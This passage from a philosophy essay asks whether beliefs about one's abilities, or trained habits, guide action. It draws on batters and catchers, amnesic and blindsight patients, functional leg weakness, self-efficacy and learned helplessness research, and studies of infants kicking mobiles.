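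On this view, the batter believes both that she follows the ball all the way and that she looks ahead of it. Intellectualists therefore have to explain how people can hold contradictory beliefs, and why one belief rather than the other guides what they do at a given moment. Andy Egan appeals to the divided mind that Amaya discussed in connection with slips, and holds that people act on whichever beliefs are active at the time. This explanation works well enough if the batter looks ahead during the game and gives her mistaken account of it afterwards.

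But the belief the batter can report and her implicit belief both seem to be active during the same swing. While she looks ahead, she is presumably trying to follow the ball, as her coach taught her. Trying to do so also helps her keep her head still and ignore distractions. An intellectualist could reply that the belief she can report guides what she tries to do, while the implicit one guides the details. That may be so, but others draw the same division of labour between intentions and the motor system, and calling whatever guides the details a belief does not explain how it works.

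Brownstein and Michaelson add that philosophers usually appeal to a divided mind to explain irrationality, such as someone's failure to put two of her beliefs together. But a good batter isn't irrational in how she bats. Her movements fit together well, and the only conflict is between what she does and what she says about it. Brownstein and Michaelson think it simpler to suppose that people have two kinds of mental state, one that guides action and one that aims at truth, which don't have to agree.

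Brownstein and Michaelson's most important objection is that whatever guides a batter's eyes doesn't respond to evidence as beliefs do. Albert Pujols and Barry Bonds, among the best hitters in baseball, missed pitch after pitch from Jennie Finch of the United States softball team, even though a softball is bigger than a baseball and Finch threw more slowly than the pitchers they were used to. Every miss was evidence that their way of watching the ball wasn't working, yet they kept missing. Brownstein and Michaelson conclude that these hitters needed practice rather than a new belief.

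This example is weaker than it looks. If a hitter believed that his usual method was a way to hit a *baseball*, missing a softball gave him no reason to drop that belief. He could tell from his misses that something was wrong, but not what to do instead, so he might well have gone on missing however reasonable he was. A better test would be to tell him exactly where to look and see whether he could then do it. Brownstein and Michaelson are probably right to expect that this would make no difference, but that is a prediction, not a result.

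An intellectualist could also try to avoid the contradiction by treating the implicit belief as one the batter would express by saying "this is how I hit the ball", with her own experience of batting in mind, a possibility Brownstein and Michaelson mention. She could then be right about *this* way while describing it wrongly, just as someone can know that the man who waters her plants is reliable but deny that her bank manager is, not realising that they are the same man. This seems a good defence of the claim that she knows how to bat. But the belief has too little content to explain where she looks, since it would be just as true, and she would be just as confident of it, if she hit the ball in some other way. The trained disposition that "this" picks out would still have to explain why her eyes go to one spot and not another.

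### Beliefs as dispositions

Everyone in this debate agrees that the batter has a disposition that guides her eyes. Some philosophers hold that beliefs are themselves dispositions, so perhaps no further argument is necessary to show that she has the belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote an influential definition by Robert Stalnaker, which says roughly this:

A person believes that P if and only if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires, whatever they are, if P and her other beliefs were true.

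On this definition, the woman in the kitchen believes that there is water in the kettle because she is disposed to switch it on if she wants tea, to empty it if she wants to pack it, and to carry it carefully if she wants a dry floor. She need not ever say so to herself. The batter wants to hit the ball and flicks her eyes to a certain spot. This would help her if looking ahead were a way to hit the ball, so she seems to believe that it is.

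Stalnaker's definition doesn't support the reply that a false belief explains the driver's slip. Turning left at the lights would get her home if she still lived at the flat, but the definition requires her to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires, "whatever they are", if she lived there. If she wanted a parcel the next day, she would have it sent to the new address, and if she wanted to impress a colleague, she would describe the new kitchen. She has one disposition that fits the belief that she lives at the flat and many that don't. On Ruth Barcan Marcus's looser definition, someone believes something if she is disposed to act as if it were so in certain circumstances, which include her desires and needs. If being at those lights and wanting to go home were enough, the driver would count as believing that she lives at the flat. A dispositional theory therefore counts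 habits as beliefs only if it allows a very narrow disposition to be a belief.

Definitions like Stalnaker's also leave it unclear what the batter believes. Her eye movement would help her if looking ahead were a way to hit the ball, but it would help her just as much if the ball were about to reach the spot she looks at. She may believe only the second of these, which she could probably report. To find out which she believes, we would have to look at what else she is disposed to do, but the disposition that directs her eyes seems to affect little else.

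### In-between cases

Some people's words and actions conflict in many more situations than the batter's do. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, imagines Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that badly paid workers deserve as much respect as anyone, and argues about it with his uncle. But Daniel defers to doctors and lawyers without thinking, while he has to make an effort to be nice to the man who clears his table, and the effort comes out as condescension. He would hardly notice a well-dressed customer interrupting a poorly dressed one, but would think the reverse rude. Daniel has all these tendencies all the time, so he isn't wavering between two opinions.

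Philosophers disagree about whether Daniel believes that badly paid workers deserve equal respect. Some say that he does. L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act on it. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman also say that people like Daniel believe what they endorse, and attribute the rest of these people's behaviour to habit, emotion or association. Gendler calls an automatic response of this kind an "alief". Schwitzgebel thinks that no simple answer is right. On his view, to believe something is to have a whole pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways, and Daniel has only part of the pattern. He is an in-between case, just as someone who is brave on a mountain but cowardly at the dentist is only partly brave.

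Daniel is an in-between case, but the batter and the catcher are much closer to one end of the range. A student who thinks that his gaze falls as he catches a ball will say so, draw it on a diagram and perhaps teach it to his children. Only the way he runs doesn't fit that belief. He has most of the dispositions that go with the false belief and almost none of those that go with the true one, so even someone who accepts a dispositional theory has reason to doubt that he implicitly believes the truth.

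### Beliefs as representations

Many philosophers of mind hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and has the right effects on what one thinks and does, so no pattern of dispositions is enough by itself. Jerry Fodor, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, required that such states can be true or false, that they have causal powers, and that most of what common sense says about beliefs and desires is true of them. On this view, two people could behave the same way while only one acted from a belief, because their behavior had different internal causes.

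Reed and colleagues suggest that a catcher's rule, to run so that the gaze keeps rising more and more slowly, is built into the strengths of the connections between nerve cells rather than stored in the brain as an instruction. McLeod and another researcher had shown that this was possible with a simulated network, which received the changing angle of gaze and produced faster or slower running. They selected the networks that got closest to the ball, recombined them and repeated the process. After about fifty rounds, the network ran the way people do, although nobody had given it the rule.

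Reed and colleagues call this knowledge, but they add that connection strengths can't be freely combined with other representations, which is why nobody can report the rule. If that is right, the rule probably fails Fodor's third condition, since we ordinarily expect people to draw conclusions from what they believe. The rule is more like the capacity that Carroll's tortoise lacked. The network must register how the angle is changing at each moment, and that might count as a representation that is true or false, but a representation that one's gaze is slowing down is not a belief about how to catch.

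Philosophers have applied both kinds of theory to artificial systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that combine a large language model with a written record of observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town built in 2023, one such agent had the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party and invited its neighbours. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like this have beliefs on Stalnaker's definition, because of how they are disposed to act, and also on Fodor's, because the sentences in the record are true or false and affect what the agents do. On Schwitzgebel's view, they would be borderline cases at most if they have no conscious experience. The supposed belief in each case is a sentence in the agent's record, not a tendency of the trained network that reads it.

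### Three tests

The arguments on both sides rely on similar signs of belief. One is that a belief combines with the agent's other beliefs to yield new conclusions. Amaya uses this test when she asks whether the driver would work out a detour to the flat. Reed and colleagues also use it to answer the objection that catchers might be controlling something other than the angle of their gaze. Any such quantity would have to be so closely related to the angle that someone aware of it could easily work out what her gaze was doing, but people couldn't do this even when the researchers asked them directly.

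Another sign of belief is that it responds to evidence. Someone who picks up a milk carton and finds it almost weightless stops believing there is milk in it. But this test is not straightforward, because people hold on to some beliefs despite excellent evidence, and trained dispositions do change when they lead to failure, though usually over many trials. Beliefs and trained dispositions differ most clearly in how they respond to words. Telling the tea drinker that her mug is glued to the table is enough to change what she believes about it at once, but telling a catcher the truth about her gaze probably won't change how she runs.

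The last sign of a belief is that an agent can use it for many different goals, as Stalnaker's definition requires. The state that guides a catcher serves few goals. Reed and colleagues suggest that people may also use the same pattern of rising gaze to avoid things that would hit them, but they think it is useful for little else.

The tests don't always agree, as a comparison of four of the examples suggests:

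| What guides the agent | Combines with other beliefs | Changes when she or he learns better | Serves different goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's belief about her new address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her habit of turning left at the lights | Apparently not | Slowly, with practice | Hardly |
| The catcher's control of her gaze | Apparently not | Probably not | Catching, and perhaps dodging |
| Daniel's attitude to badly paid workers | Often | Not much | Yes |

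Most of these entries are judgements about what the agent would do, and experiments could prove some of them wrong. In shops, restaurants and aeroplanes, Daniel's attitude affects both how he behaves and how he interprets other people's behaviour. It therefore looks much more like a belief than the catcher's control of her gaze does, although knowing about it hasn't rid him of it.

An intellectualist could respond by lowering the standard for belief. On one theory, the mind automatically believes every idea it entertains, so a person who merely considers whether dogs are made of paper briefly believes that they are. If forming a belief takes so little, it is easier to credit the batter with one. Brownstein and Michaelson point out that intellectualists often claim to respect how people ordinarily talk about know-how, but that people do not ordinarily talk about belief this way.

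### What is fact and what is wording

Much of the dispute is about facts, such as whether telling a batter where to look changes where she looks, whether a catcher can use what guides her running to answer a question, and whether her brain stores the rule separately or only in the connections that carry it out. Two philosophers who disagree about what a belief is could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether to call the guiding state a belief, which no further experiment would settle.

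Schwitzgebel thinks that in such cases we can choose whether to apply the word "belief", and should decide by asking what we want the word for. We use it both to report what people would say and to explain what they do. Usually the same answer serves both purposes, but in Daniel's case it doesn't. Schwitzgebel would use "belief" for the overall pattern of how people live and "judgement" for what they sincerely endorse, partly because people too easily think well of themselves for having admirable opinions. This moral reason has little bearing on batters, since they don't think better of themselves for believing that they watch the ball.

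In answering the selection question, we use the word "belief" for a different purpose. The belief view is supposed to explain, in a way its rivals don't, why an agent does one thing rather than another that she could also do. If every disposition that guides action were a belief, then Sam would start with his right cheek because of a belief about cheeks, and nothing he did could count against the view. We would also lose a useful contrast. A rat with little training stops pressing the lever when its food goes bad, while a rat with a lot of training carries on. Saying that both act on beliefs doesn't explain this difference, and we would need another pair of words to describe it.

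## Using an ability one does not believe one has

The driver who parks outside her old flat has no doubt that she can drive there, and the batter who is wrong about her eyes rightly believes that she can hit the ball, so neither case shows whether an agent must believe she has an ability in order to exercise it. To test that, we need people who can do something but don't believe that they can. Some of them have no opinion, perhaps because they have forgotten ever learning to do it, while others are convinced that they can't. This difference matters because Luthra's account of relying on one's own body allows the first group to exercise the ability, but not the second.

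### Practice that nobody remembers

In 1953, when Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., was 27, a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. His seizures became rarer, but from then on he forgot almost everything new within minutes. The psychologist Brenda Milner later had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the page only in a mirror. According to *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems* (De Brigard, 2019), he completed 39 trials over three days and became steadily faster and more accurate, though he never remembered having tried the task before. A textbook graph, Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, shows similar progress in a later version with seven trials per session. H.M. did this version on three successive days and again after a week, 15 days and nearly a year.

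H.M. had been drawing since childhood, and nothing suggests that he doubted he could draw a line round a star, so his case does not clearly show someone using an ability he didn't believe he had. He had no idea, though, that he had become good at doing it while looking in a mirror. His practice explains why he did it well, but he attempted it because Milner asked him to and he was willing.

Wallis (2008), in *Consciousness, context, and know-how*, used patients with amnesia to argue against intellectualism. They learn how to do new things but seem unable to form the new beliefs that, according to intellectualists, make up this know-how. Wallis concludes that know-how requires an ability and the capacities for exploiting it, but not awareness of one's purpose or explicit knowledge of rules. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, argues against the reply that the patients have unconscious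 beliefs, which Brownstein and Michaelson later found plausible. Most of us tacitly believe that there are fewer than a million people in the room, and we agree as soon as someone mentions it, but H.M. would not agree that he had done the task before. Nothing he said or did, apart from the task itself, suggested that he had beliefs about how to do it.

The appeal to what H.M. would deny is not quite fair, because he would deny having done the task before, which concerns his past rather than how to do the task. Bzdak also relies on the theory that nobody can retain new propositional attitudes without a hippocampus, which De Brigard shows is too strong. When H.M. saw pairs of names and had to say which belonged to a famous person, he correctly picked 88% of the people who had become famous since his operation, and he could say precisely what a dozen of them were famous for. His motor learning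 was also patchier than Wallis's argument suggests. Healthy people learned the path through one maze in about 17 trials, while H.M. had still not learned it after 215 trials and 2,877 errors.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013) give a different reply in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*. They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task. They divide a skill into knowledge of what to do, including how to start, and motor acuity, which is how precisely and smoothly one does it. Practice improved H.M.'s acuity, but someone had to give him the knowledge again each day. They cite a study in which amnesic patients got better at using unfamiliar tools, but only if someone explained the tools to them every day. If this is generally true, amnesia supports the belief view about selection, because what these patients do depends on what they have just been told.

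An earlier paper, *Towards a computational neuropsychology of action* (Krakauer and Shadmehr, 2007), describes an apparent exception. In the experiment, H.M. held the handle of a robot arm and used it to move a cursor to targets on a screen, while the robot pushed his hand off course. At the start he sat quietly and waited for instructions, as new volunteers do. When he came back four hours later, he said that he had never seen the machine and didn't know what it was for. The researchers had pushed the arm aside, but he sat down, reached for the handle without being asked, pulled it towards him and looked at the screen. When a target appeared, he moved as if he expected the robot to push him again.

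Instructions don't explain why H.M. reached for the handle. Krakauer and Shadmehr suggest that he had come to associate the machine with reward. Targets exploded when he hit them in time, and this seems to have reminded him of hunting birds as a boy, a memory he retold many times with pleasure. They expect he would have been reluctant to touch the handle if it had shocked him. A 1911 report by the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède makes this plausible. He described pricking an amnesic woman's hand with a pin hidden in his own. Afterwards she wouldn't shake hands with him, though she couldn't remember why.

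The robot story is an uncontrolled observation of one man, and H.M. could presumably see that he was able to grasp a handle. He seems to have lacked any belief that he could move a cursor with it, or that anything good would come of doing so. The episode is therefore better evidence against the need for an outcome belief than against the need for an ability belief.

Conscious memory still affects how people use what they have learned. In *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning*, McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues tested L.S.J., a woman who had lost almost all of her hippocampus on both sides after a viral infection. Over three days, she and ten healthy people of about her age reached for targets while a computer reversed their movements from left to right. Her errors shrank by 23 degrees on average and theirs by 27. When the reversal ended, the others easily returned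 to normal reaching, but she tended to keep reaching as if it were still in place.

L.S.J. also needed a goal that she could keep in mind. In a trial version of the reaching task, she kept forgetting that she was meant to move one circle onto another. She had been a keen amateur pilot, and the problem disappeared when the researchers turned the circles into an aeroplane and a runway. De Brigard reports that Suzanne Corkin, who studied H.M. for decades, suggested that he may have had little motivation to beat his earlier scores because he didn't remember them or recognise the equipment. If so, lacking a belief about how well he could do didn't stop H.M. from using his ability, but it may have affected how hard he tried.

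### Guessing better than chance

In *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) asked amnesic patients to predict rain or sunshine from cards on a screen. Each card made one kind of weather more likely without guaranteeing it, so remembering a particular trial helped little. The amnesic patients learned to predict the weather as well as healthy people did but remembered very little about the session. People with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the striatum, remembered the session but didn't learn the task.

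Other findings complicate this contrast. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older adults also did badly on the weather task, and that success at it seemed to depend on explicit reasoning. De Brigard adds that amnesic patients fail at similar tasks when the feedback comes several seconds late. But even if Knowlton and colleagues are right, their patients knew that they could choose "rain" or "sunshine", and the researchers had asked them to choose. Their training explains why they chose one over the other, which they could do without believing that they were any good at predicting.

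People with blindsight can use a visual ability that they deny having. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost the left half of his field of vision after surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. He said he saw nothing there. When the researchers asked him to guess where a light had appeared and point to it, he was surprisingly accurate, and he could also tell an X from an O if they were large enough. He was astonished by his results and insisted he had only been guessing.

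D.B. pointed to the light although he didn't believe he could. The researchers had asked him to guess, so he was trying only to point somewhere, which he had no doubt he could do. An ability he didn't believe he had then determined where his finger went.

These patients make little use of what their eyes register when nobody asks them to guess. The philosopher Ned Block, drawing on work by the psychologist Anthony Marcel, notes that a thirsty patient won't reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who has trained himself to guess without prompting, so that the thought that there is a glass on his left just comes to him. He would presumably reach for it. This is good evidence that belief matters, but the belief the real patient lacks is that there is a glass there, and he may be quite sure that he could reach one if there were.

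One patient did use his blindsight without prompting. T.N. was a doctor who had lost all his sight after two strokes, and he normally walked with a cane. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he walked without it down a corridor where they had put boxes and chairs. He steered round all of them, though he wasn't aware of seeing any. The echoes of his footsteps may have helped him somewhat. In an earlier experiment, when he had to guess which emotion a face showed, he was right only 59% of the time, against 50% by chance.

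T.N. had already decided to walk down the corridor, and his steering served that intention, much as a grip serves the intention to drink. The thirsty patient doesn't know that reaching to the left would serve any intention he has. The two cases are compatible because vision that a patient doesn't believe he has can guide how he carries out an intention, but seldom leads him to form a new one. H.M.'s case is harder to reconcile with this, because his reach for the handle began a new action.

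Ian Phillips (2021) disputes that people with blindsight are unaware of what they respond to. He argues that they have faint, degraded conscious vision and are cautious about reporting it. D.B. sometimes mentioned a feeling that something was there. If Phillips is right, D.B. may have had slight confidence that he could find the light, which would make him an example of doubt about an ability rather than disbelief in it.

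### Functional leg weakness

A person with functional weakness can't move a limb normally, although no damage to her nerves or muscles explains it. In 1908 the American physician Charles Hoover described a way to detect this in the legs. The patient lies on her back, and the examiner asks her to press the heel of her weak leg into the bed, which requires extending her hip. She can hardly do it. But when the examiner asks her to raise her other leg against resistance, the weak leg presses down with normal strength, because people automatically brace one leg when they lift the other.

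McWhirter and colleagues (2011) looked for Hoover's sign in 337 people with suspected strokes. They found it in five of the eight whose leg weakness was functional, and in nobody whose weakness came from a stroke. The study was not blinded, and eight is a small sample. The test also can't distinguish functional weakness from pretending, and Hoover recommended it for exposing malingerers as well. The sign is relevant to ability beliefs only if the patient sincerely thinks she can't press her leg down. Neurologists now generally accept that most such patients do think this.

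It is doubtful whether she exercises the ability to extend her hip when she raises the other leg. Mayr and Vetter would ask whether she controls the movement, and she seems to control it no more than she controls a blush. But the downward push serves something she is doing on purpose, and Luthra allows such mechanisms to be part of an agent's own control. She is probably best described as exercising her ability to raise her good leg, with bracing the weak one as part of doing so. She can't extend her hip as an action in its own right because she can't initiate it, and Vetter and Jaster think that having an ability requires being able to initiate the action. If so, Hoover's sign is not a case of someone performing an action she believes she can't perform.

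Functional leg weakness may be a case in which disbelief blocks an action. Edwards and colleagues (2012) propose that functional symptoms come from an abnormally strong expectation about the limb, which takes effect when the patient attends to the limb. On this theory, the weak leg works when she raises the other one because her attention is elsewhere. But the weakness could instead cause the disbelief, since anyone who keeps trying and failing to move her leg will come to believe that it is weak. The expectation in this theory also belongs partly to the motor system, so it need not be a belief that she could report.

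Jon Stone and Mark Edwards recommend showing patients their own Hoover's sign as proof that the leg can work. If seeing the sign were enough to restore movement, that would be strong evidence that disbelief had been the obstacle. But treatment usually combines such explanations with physiotherapy, so it is hard to tell how much the change of belief contributes.

### Confidence and performance

Most research on ability beliefs has been about healthy people. In 1977 the psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term "self-efficacy" for a person's confidence that she can carry out a course of action. He distinguished this confidence from her expectation about what the action will lead to. His distinction is much the same as the one between ability beliefs and outcome beliefs.

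In an early study, Bandura and two colleagues treated adults who were terrified of snakes. Some handled a boa constrictor with a therapist's help, while others only watched the therapist handle it. Both groups then rated whether they could do each of a series of tasks, from approaching a snake to letting it crawl over their laps. Their ratings matched what they then did on more than 80% of the tasks. Past success couldn't explain the remaining differences within the first group, because everyone in it had managed every task during treatment.

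Irving Kirsch doubted that these ratings were about ability. In a 1982 study, he asked people who had said they couldn't approach a snake whether they could do it for money. Most said they could if the sum were large enough. Money made much less difference to whether they thought they could throw a ball of paper into a distant basket. When people say "I can't" about a snake, they often seem to mean that they won't. Such a rating predicts behaviour well because it is partly a prediction of behaviour, or a report of what the person is willing to do. The man who can't touch red sweets raises the same difficulty, since it is hard to separate what he is unable to do from what he can't bring himself to do.

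Stajkovic and Luthans (1998) combined 114 studies of ordinary work and found an average correlation of 0.38 between self-efficacy and performance. But people who are good at something usually know it, so there would be a correlation even if confidence had no effect. Sitzmann and Yeo (2013) therefore combined studies that had followed the same people over time. Self-efficacy correlated with performance at 0.23, but this fell to 0.06 when they allowed for people's general tendency to improve. The correlation between past performance and self-efficacy fell less, from 0.40 to 0.30. Confidence seems to be more a result of success than a cause of it.

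Experiments that change people's confidence directly are more informative. Weinberg, Gould and Jackson (1979) had students compete at holding a leg in the air. The opponent, who was secretly working with the experimenters and always won, was presented as either a track athlete or someone recovering from a knee injury. Students who thought they faced the injured opponent held out longer, especially after losing once. However, Vancouver and colleagues (2002) found that people played the logic game Mastermind worse after the researchers raised their confidence at it, apparently because they took less care. The experiments show that confidence affects how long and how carefully people use an ability. But nobody in either experiment doubted that they could lift a leg or make a move in a game, so neither tested whether people can use an ability they don't believe they have.

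### Helplessness

In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published an experiment on 24 dogs. Eight of the dogs received electric shocks in a harness and could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received the same shocks but could not stop them, and the last eight received none. A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box where it could escape further shocks by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine trials out of ten. Only one of the dogs that had received no earlier shocks did as badly, and none of the dogs that had been able to stop them did.

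Seligman and Maier proposed that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. This would be an outcome belief, since a dog could expect jumping to bring no relief without doubting that it could jump. Still, the case is often taken as the clearest example of a negative belief that prevents an animal from using an ability it has.

Maier and Seligman reversed the explanation in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), after decades of research on rats. They now hold that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock, caused by activity in certain serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem. Animals instead learn that they have control, and part of the prefrontal cortex then inhibits these cells, so the animals go on trying to escape. In one experiment, researchers temporarily shut down this part of the cortex in rats that could stop shocks by turning a wheel.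 The rats turned the wheel as well as ever, but later they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

On the new account, a helpless dog hasn't concluded anything about its prospects, so its passivity is no longer evidence that disbelief blocks action. The rats with the inactive cortex are even evidence that an animal can use an ability to escape without registering that it has control. But the revision also suggests that merely lacking an expectation of control can sometimes be enough to keep an animal passive, though apparently only after long exposure to shock. Seven of the eight dogs that had received no shocks in the harness did not show the same failure, although they had learned nothing about controlling shocks either.

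### What disbelief can block

A possible compromise between the belief view and its rivals is that an agent can use an ability without believing that she has it, but that disbelief can block its deliberate use. Part of this follows from Davidson's condition on intention, under which a woman who is certain that she can't open a jar can't intend to open it. But she may still twist the lid hard to show her friend how tight it is, and it may come off. Similarly, D.B.'s disbelief ruled out one intention, but the researchers' request gave him another that led to the same movement.

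Disbelief, then, mainly takes away a reason for trying. Suppose that opening the jar is worth 10 to the woman and the effort counts as −1. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of opening it, the choice rule gives trying a score of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so she tries. If she thinks she has a 5% chance, the score is −0.5, and she fetches a different jar. Strong doubt can therefore keep an ability out of use as effectively as disbelief. But if her friend's encouragement is worth 2 to her, the score rises to 1.5 and she tries after all, so even disbelief may not stop someone who has another reason to try.

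The patient with functional weakness doesn't fit this pattern, because she does try to press her leg down. If her disbelief is what stops her, it must interfere with carrying out the attempt, not with the decision to make it. The evidence for this kind of interference is weaker, since her disbelief may be a result of her weakness.

If disbelief works by removing reasons to try, it should matter much less when the agent doesn't deliberate. Suppose a man is convinced after an accident that he can't stand without help. The doorbell rings, and he is halfway out of his chair before he remembers. He would then be acting from habit without believing that he can stand, or at least while his belief that he can't is out of mind, which is the kind of case a habit theorist needs. The example is invented, but neurologists report that functional symptoms often ease when patients are thinking about something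 else.

The treatments for fear and helplessness also depend on getting the agent to act before it believes it can. Bandura's therapist helped people touch the snake while they were still sure they couldn't do it alone. Seligman and Maier repeatedly dragged helpless dogs over the barrier on a lead until the dogs began to jump by themselves.

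## First uses and new situations

Most agents first succeed at an action without anyone guiding them through it, and neither habit nor belief easily explains how. A habit comes from earlier performances, so it can't explain the first one. The law of effect can't explain it either, because reward strengthens only what an agent has already done.

The belief view has a different problem, which arises if belief in an ability has to rest on evidence:

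1. To do something intentionally, an agent must believe that she is able to do it.
2. She needs evidence for this belief.
3. Her evidence that she can do it intentionally is that she has done it intentionally before.
4. So she can't get the evidence until she has acted, and she can't act until she has the evidence.

A defender of the belief view could reject the second step, since Vetter allows that some knowledge of our abilities may be innate. But it is hard to believe that we innately know we can whistle or ride a bicycle. The third step looks weaker, because there may be other kinds of evidence.

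### New acts made of old ones

Adults can often do something new by combining things they can already do. If someone has never made paella but has chopped onions, boiled rice and followed recipes, that is good evidence that she can make it. A habit theorist can also say that her old habits of chopping and stirring produce the new dish, but must then explain why she exercises those habits in that order today. The recipe explains this only if she understands it and believes it is for paella.

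In *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, Piñeros Glasscock discusses a related problem that goes back to Aristotle. Suppose a novice has made paella once with a teacher and now makes a good one alone. She seems to make it intentionally, since she would turn down the heat if the rice began to burn. Many philosophers hold that doing something intentionally requires knowing how to do it. If they are right, she already knows how to make paella, so she can't be learning how by making it.

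One might answer that she knows how to do the steps in making paella, and is still learning how to make the dish. Piñeros Glasscock objects that some learners have no such steps to rely on. An actor may practise the peculiar frown of a historical figure and often get it wrong. When he gets it right in front of the camera, he frowns intentionally, but not by doing something else he has already mastered. Piñeros Glasscock proposes instead that know-how comes in degrees, so the actor can know to some extent how to make the frown while he is learning to make it better.

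Ability beliefs could come in degrees too. The actor might start with slight confidence that he can make the frown, enough for him to try, and each success would give him more. This makes the circle much less troubling for anyone who starts with some confidence, but it doesn't explain how a baby who has never done anything intentionally first gains confidence.

### Feeling that one is doing it

Vetter thinks we usually learn that we have an ability while acquiring it. The evidence is repeated success, together with the feeling of starting and controlling the action ourselves and the feeling of effort.

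She reaches this view partly by rejecting other sources of knowledge about abilities. A child may see a tree as climbable, but partly because the child already knows how well she climbs, and singing and counting offer nothing comparable to see. Children also understand talk about abilities before they can reason explicitly about what would happen if things were different. A single success is not enough to infer an ability, because it may be luck. Even repeated performance can mislead, since a person who blushes every day has not learned to blush at will.

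The feeling of agency is meant to distinguish exercising an ability from producing the same result by reflex or chance. Vetter compares a patient whose leg kicks when a doctor taps her knee with someone who idly kicks her leg while sitting on a bench. The two movements may look identical, but only the second feels like something the person is doing. Similarly, hitting piano keys at random might by chance produce a tune, but it wouldn't feel like playing one.

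Mandelkern finds this a bit circular, and compares it to explaining how we know about the external world by saying that we experience it. The worry is serious because Vetter holds that abilities and their exercise are part of what the feeling represents. If a baby's feeling already represents her as exercising an ability, we still need to know how she came to have a feeling with that content. Vetter could reply that explanations have to start somewhere, and that people learn about colours from experiences of colour without needing prior beliefs about them.

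That reply may be good enough for a theory of knowledge, but it doesn't explain the first performance. The baby has the feeling only once she is acting, so the feeling can't be why she acts the first time.

Mandelkern also asks why trying and succeeding should be evidence of an ability, unless having an ability has something to do with what happens when someone tries. If it does, Vetter's account may be closer to the simple conditional analysis than she intends.

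### Exploring without meaning to

In *Knowing what you can do*, Sophie Kikkert and Tom Schoonen try to break the circle by rejecting its third step. They argue that our first evidence about our abilities comes from things we do unintentionally, by exploring and imitating, while those abilities are still developing. From there, an agent comes to know in stages her "robust" abilities to act intentionally.

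An ability is robust when the agent's success is more than a fluke. In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert gives the example of a novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The novice lacks control over what he does, and he presumably couldn't do it again on another day or with another cube. Kikkert distinguishes two dimensions of robustness, control on a given occasion and the range of circumstances in which the agent can act.

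According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele distinguishes simple from intentional abilities. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll one, though she had no control over the result. This distinction affects what an agent can learn from a first success. When a baby's flailing hand first hits a rattle, the hit shows only a simple ability. If she goes on to hit the rattle when it hangs a little lower, and corrects her aim when it swings, she gets evidence of a more robust ability. The early hits can contribute to this evidence even if none of them is intentional.

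But a toddler who explores by dropping a spoon to see what will happen seems to be acting with an intention, so she would need to believe that she can drop it. The account breaks the circle only if some exploration doesn't start from such an intention. Plenty of movement starts without one. Kelso (2016) observes that we are born moving and are never still, and argues that awareness of oneself as an agent must somehow arise from this spontaneous activity.

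Imitation is a less certain starting point. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies a few weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, but in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no sign that they copied any of eleven gestures. Babies may have to explore before they can imitate. The robot that Dearden and Demiris built in *From exploration to imitation* learned in that order. It started with no information about its own motor system and tried out motor commands, or "babbled", to build models of how it could control objects. It then used those models to interpret and copy a person's actions. The models served the purpose that Vetter assigns to knowledge of one's abilities, but they didn't require the robot to start with any beliefs.

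If first movements are spontaneous, neither belief nor habit selects them. Defenders of the belief view concede little by accepting this, since they can say that belief selects movements as soon as there is evidence to support it. Habit theorists can similarly say that habit selects movements once they have been repeated. The more interesting disagreement is about what the baby acquires from her early successes.

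### Kicking a mobile

In 1969 the psychologists Carolyn Kent Rovee and David Rovee tied a cord from the ankles of babies about ten weeks old to a mobile over their cots. The more vigorously a baby kicked, the more the mobile moved. Within a few minutes these babies were kicking at least twice as often as before. Other babies, who weren't connected to the mobile, also saw it move, but their kicking didn't increase in the same way, so the sight of a moving mobile wasn't enough to make babies kick more.

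Vetter cites the experiment as evidence that two-month-olds can tell movements they control from movements they don't. The babies did respond to the difference, but Thorndike would have expected this result too. A kick happened to move the mobile, the baby enjoyed it, and kicking became more likely. This explanation doesn't require the baby to have any idea that she is moving the mobile.

Kelso offers another explanation, based on a model he developed with the physicist Armin Fuchs. The baby's kicks move the mobile, and the sight of the mobile affects her kicks, so the two form a single system that becomes coordinated without anything directing it. In his account, her sense of agency comes from this coordination. If he is right, the sense of agency could explain some of her later kicks but not the ones that produced it.

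A later experiment provides better evidence that babies learn to expect a result. In 1990 Michael Lewis and colleagues let babies between two and eight months old bring up a picture and some music by pulling a string tied to one arm. When the string stopped working, the babies looked angry and pulled harder or more often. Their anger is easier to understand if they expected the picture to appear. But that expectation would be at most an outcome belief, since a baby who keeps pulling the string hasn't obviously formed any view about whether she *can* pull it.

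### Learning a maze without food

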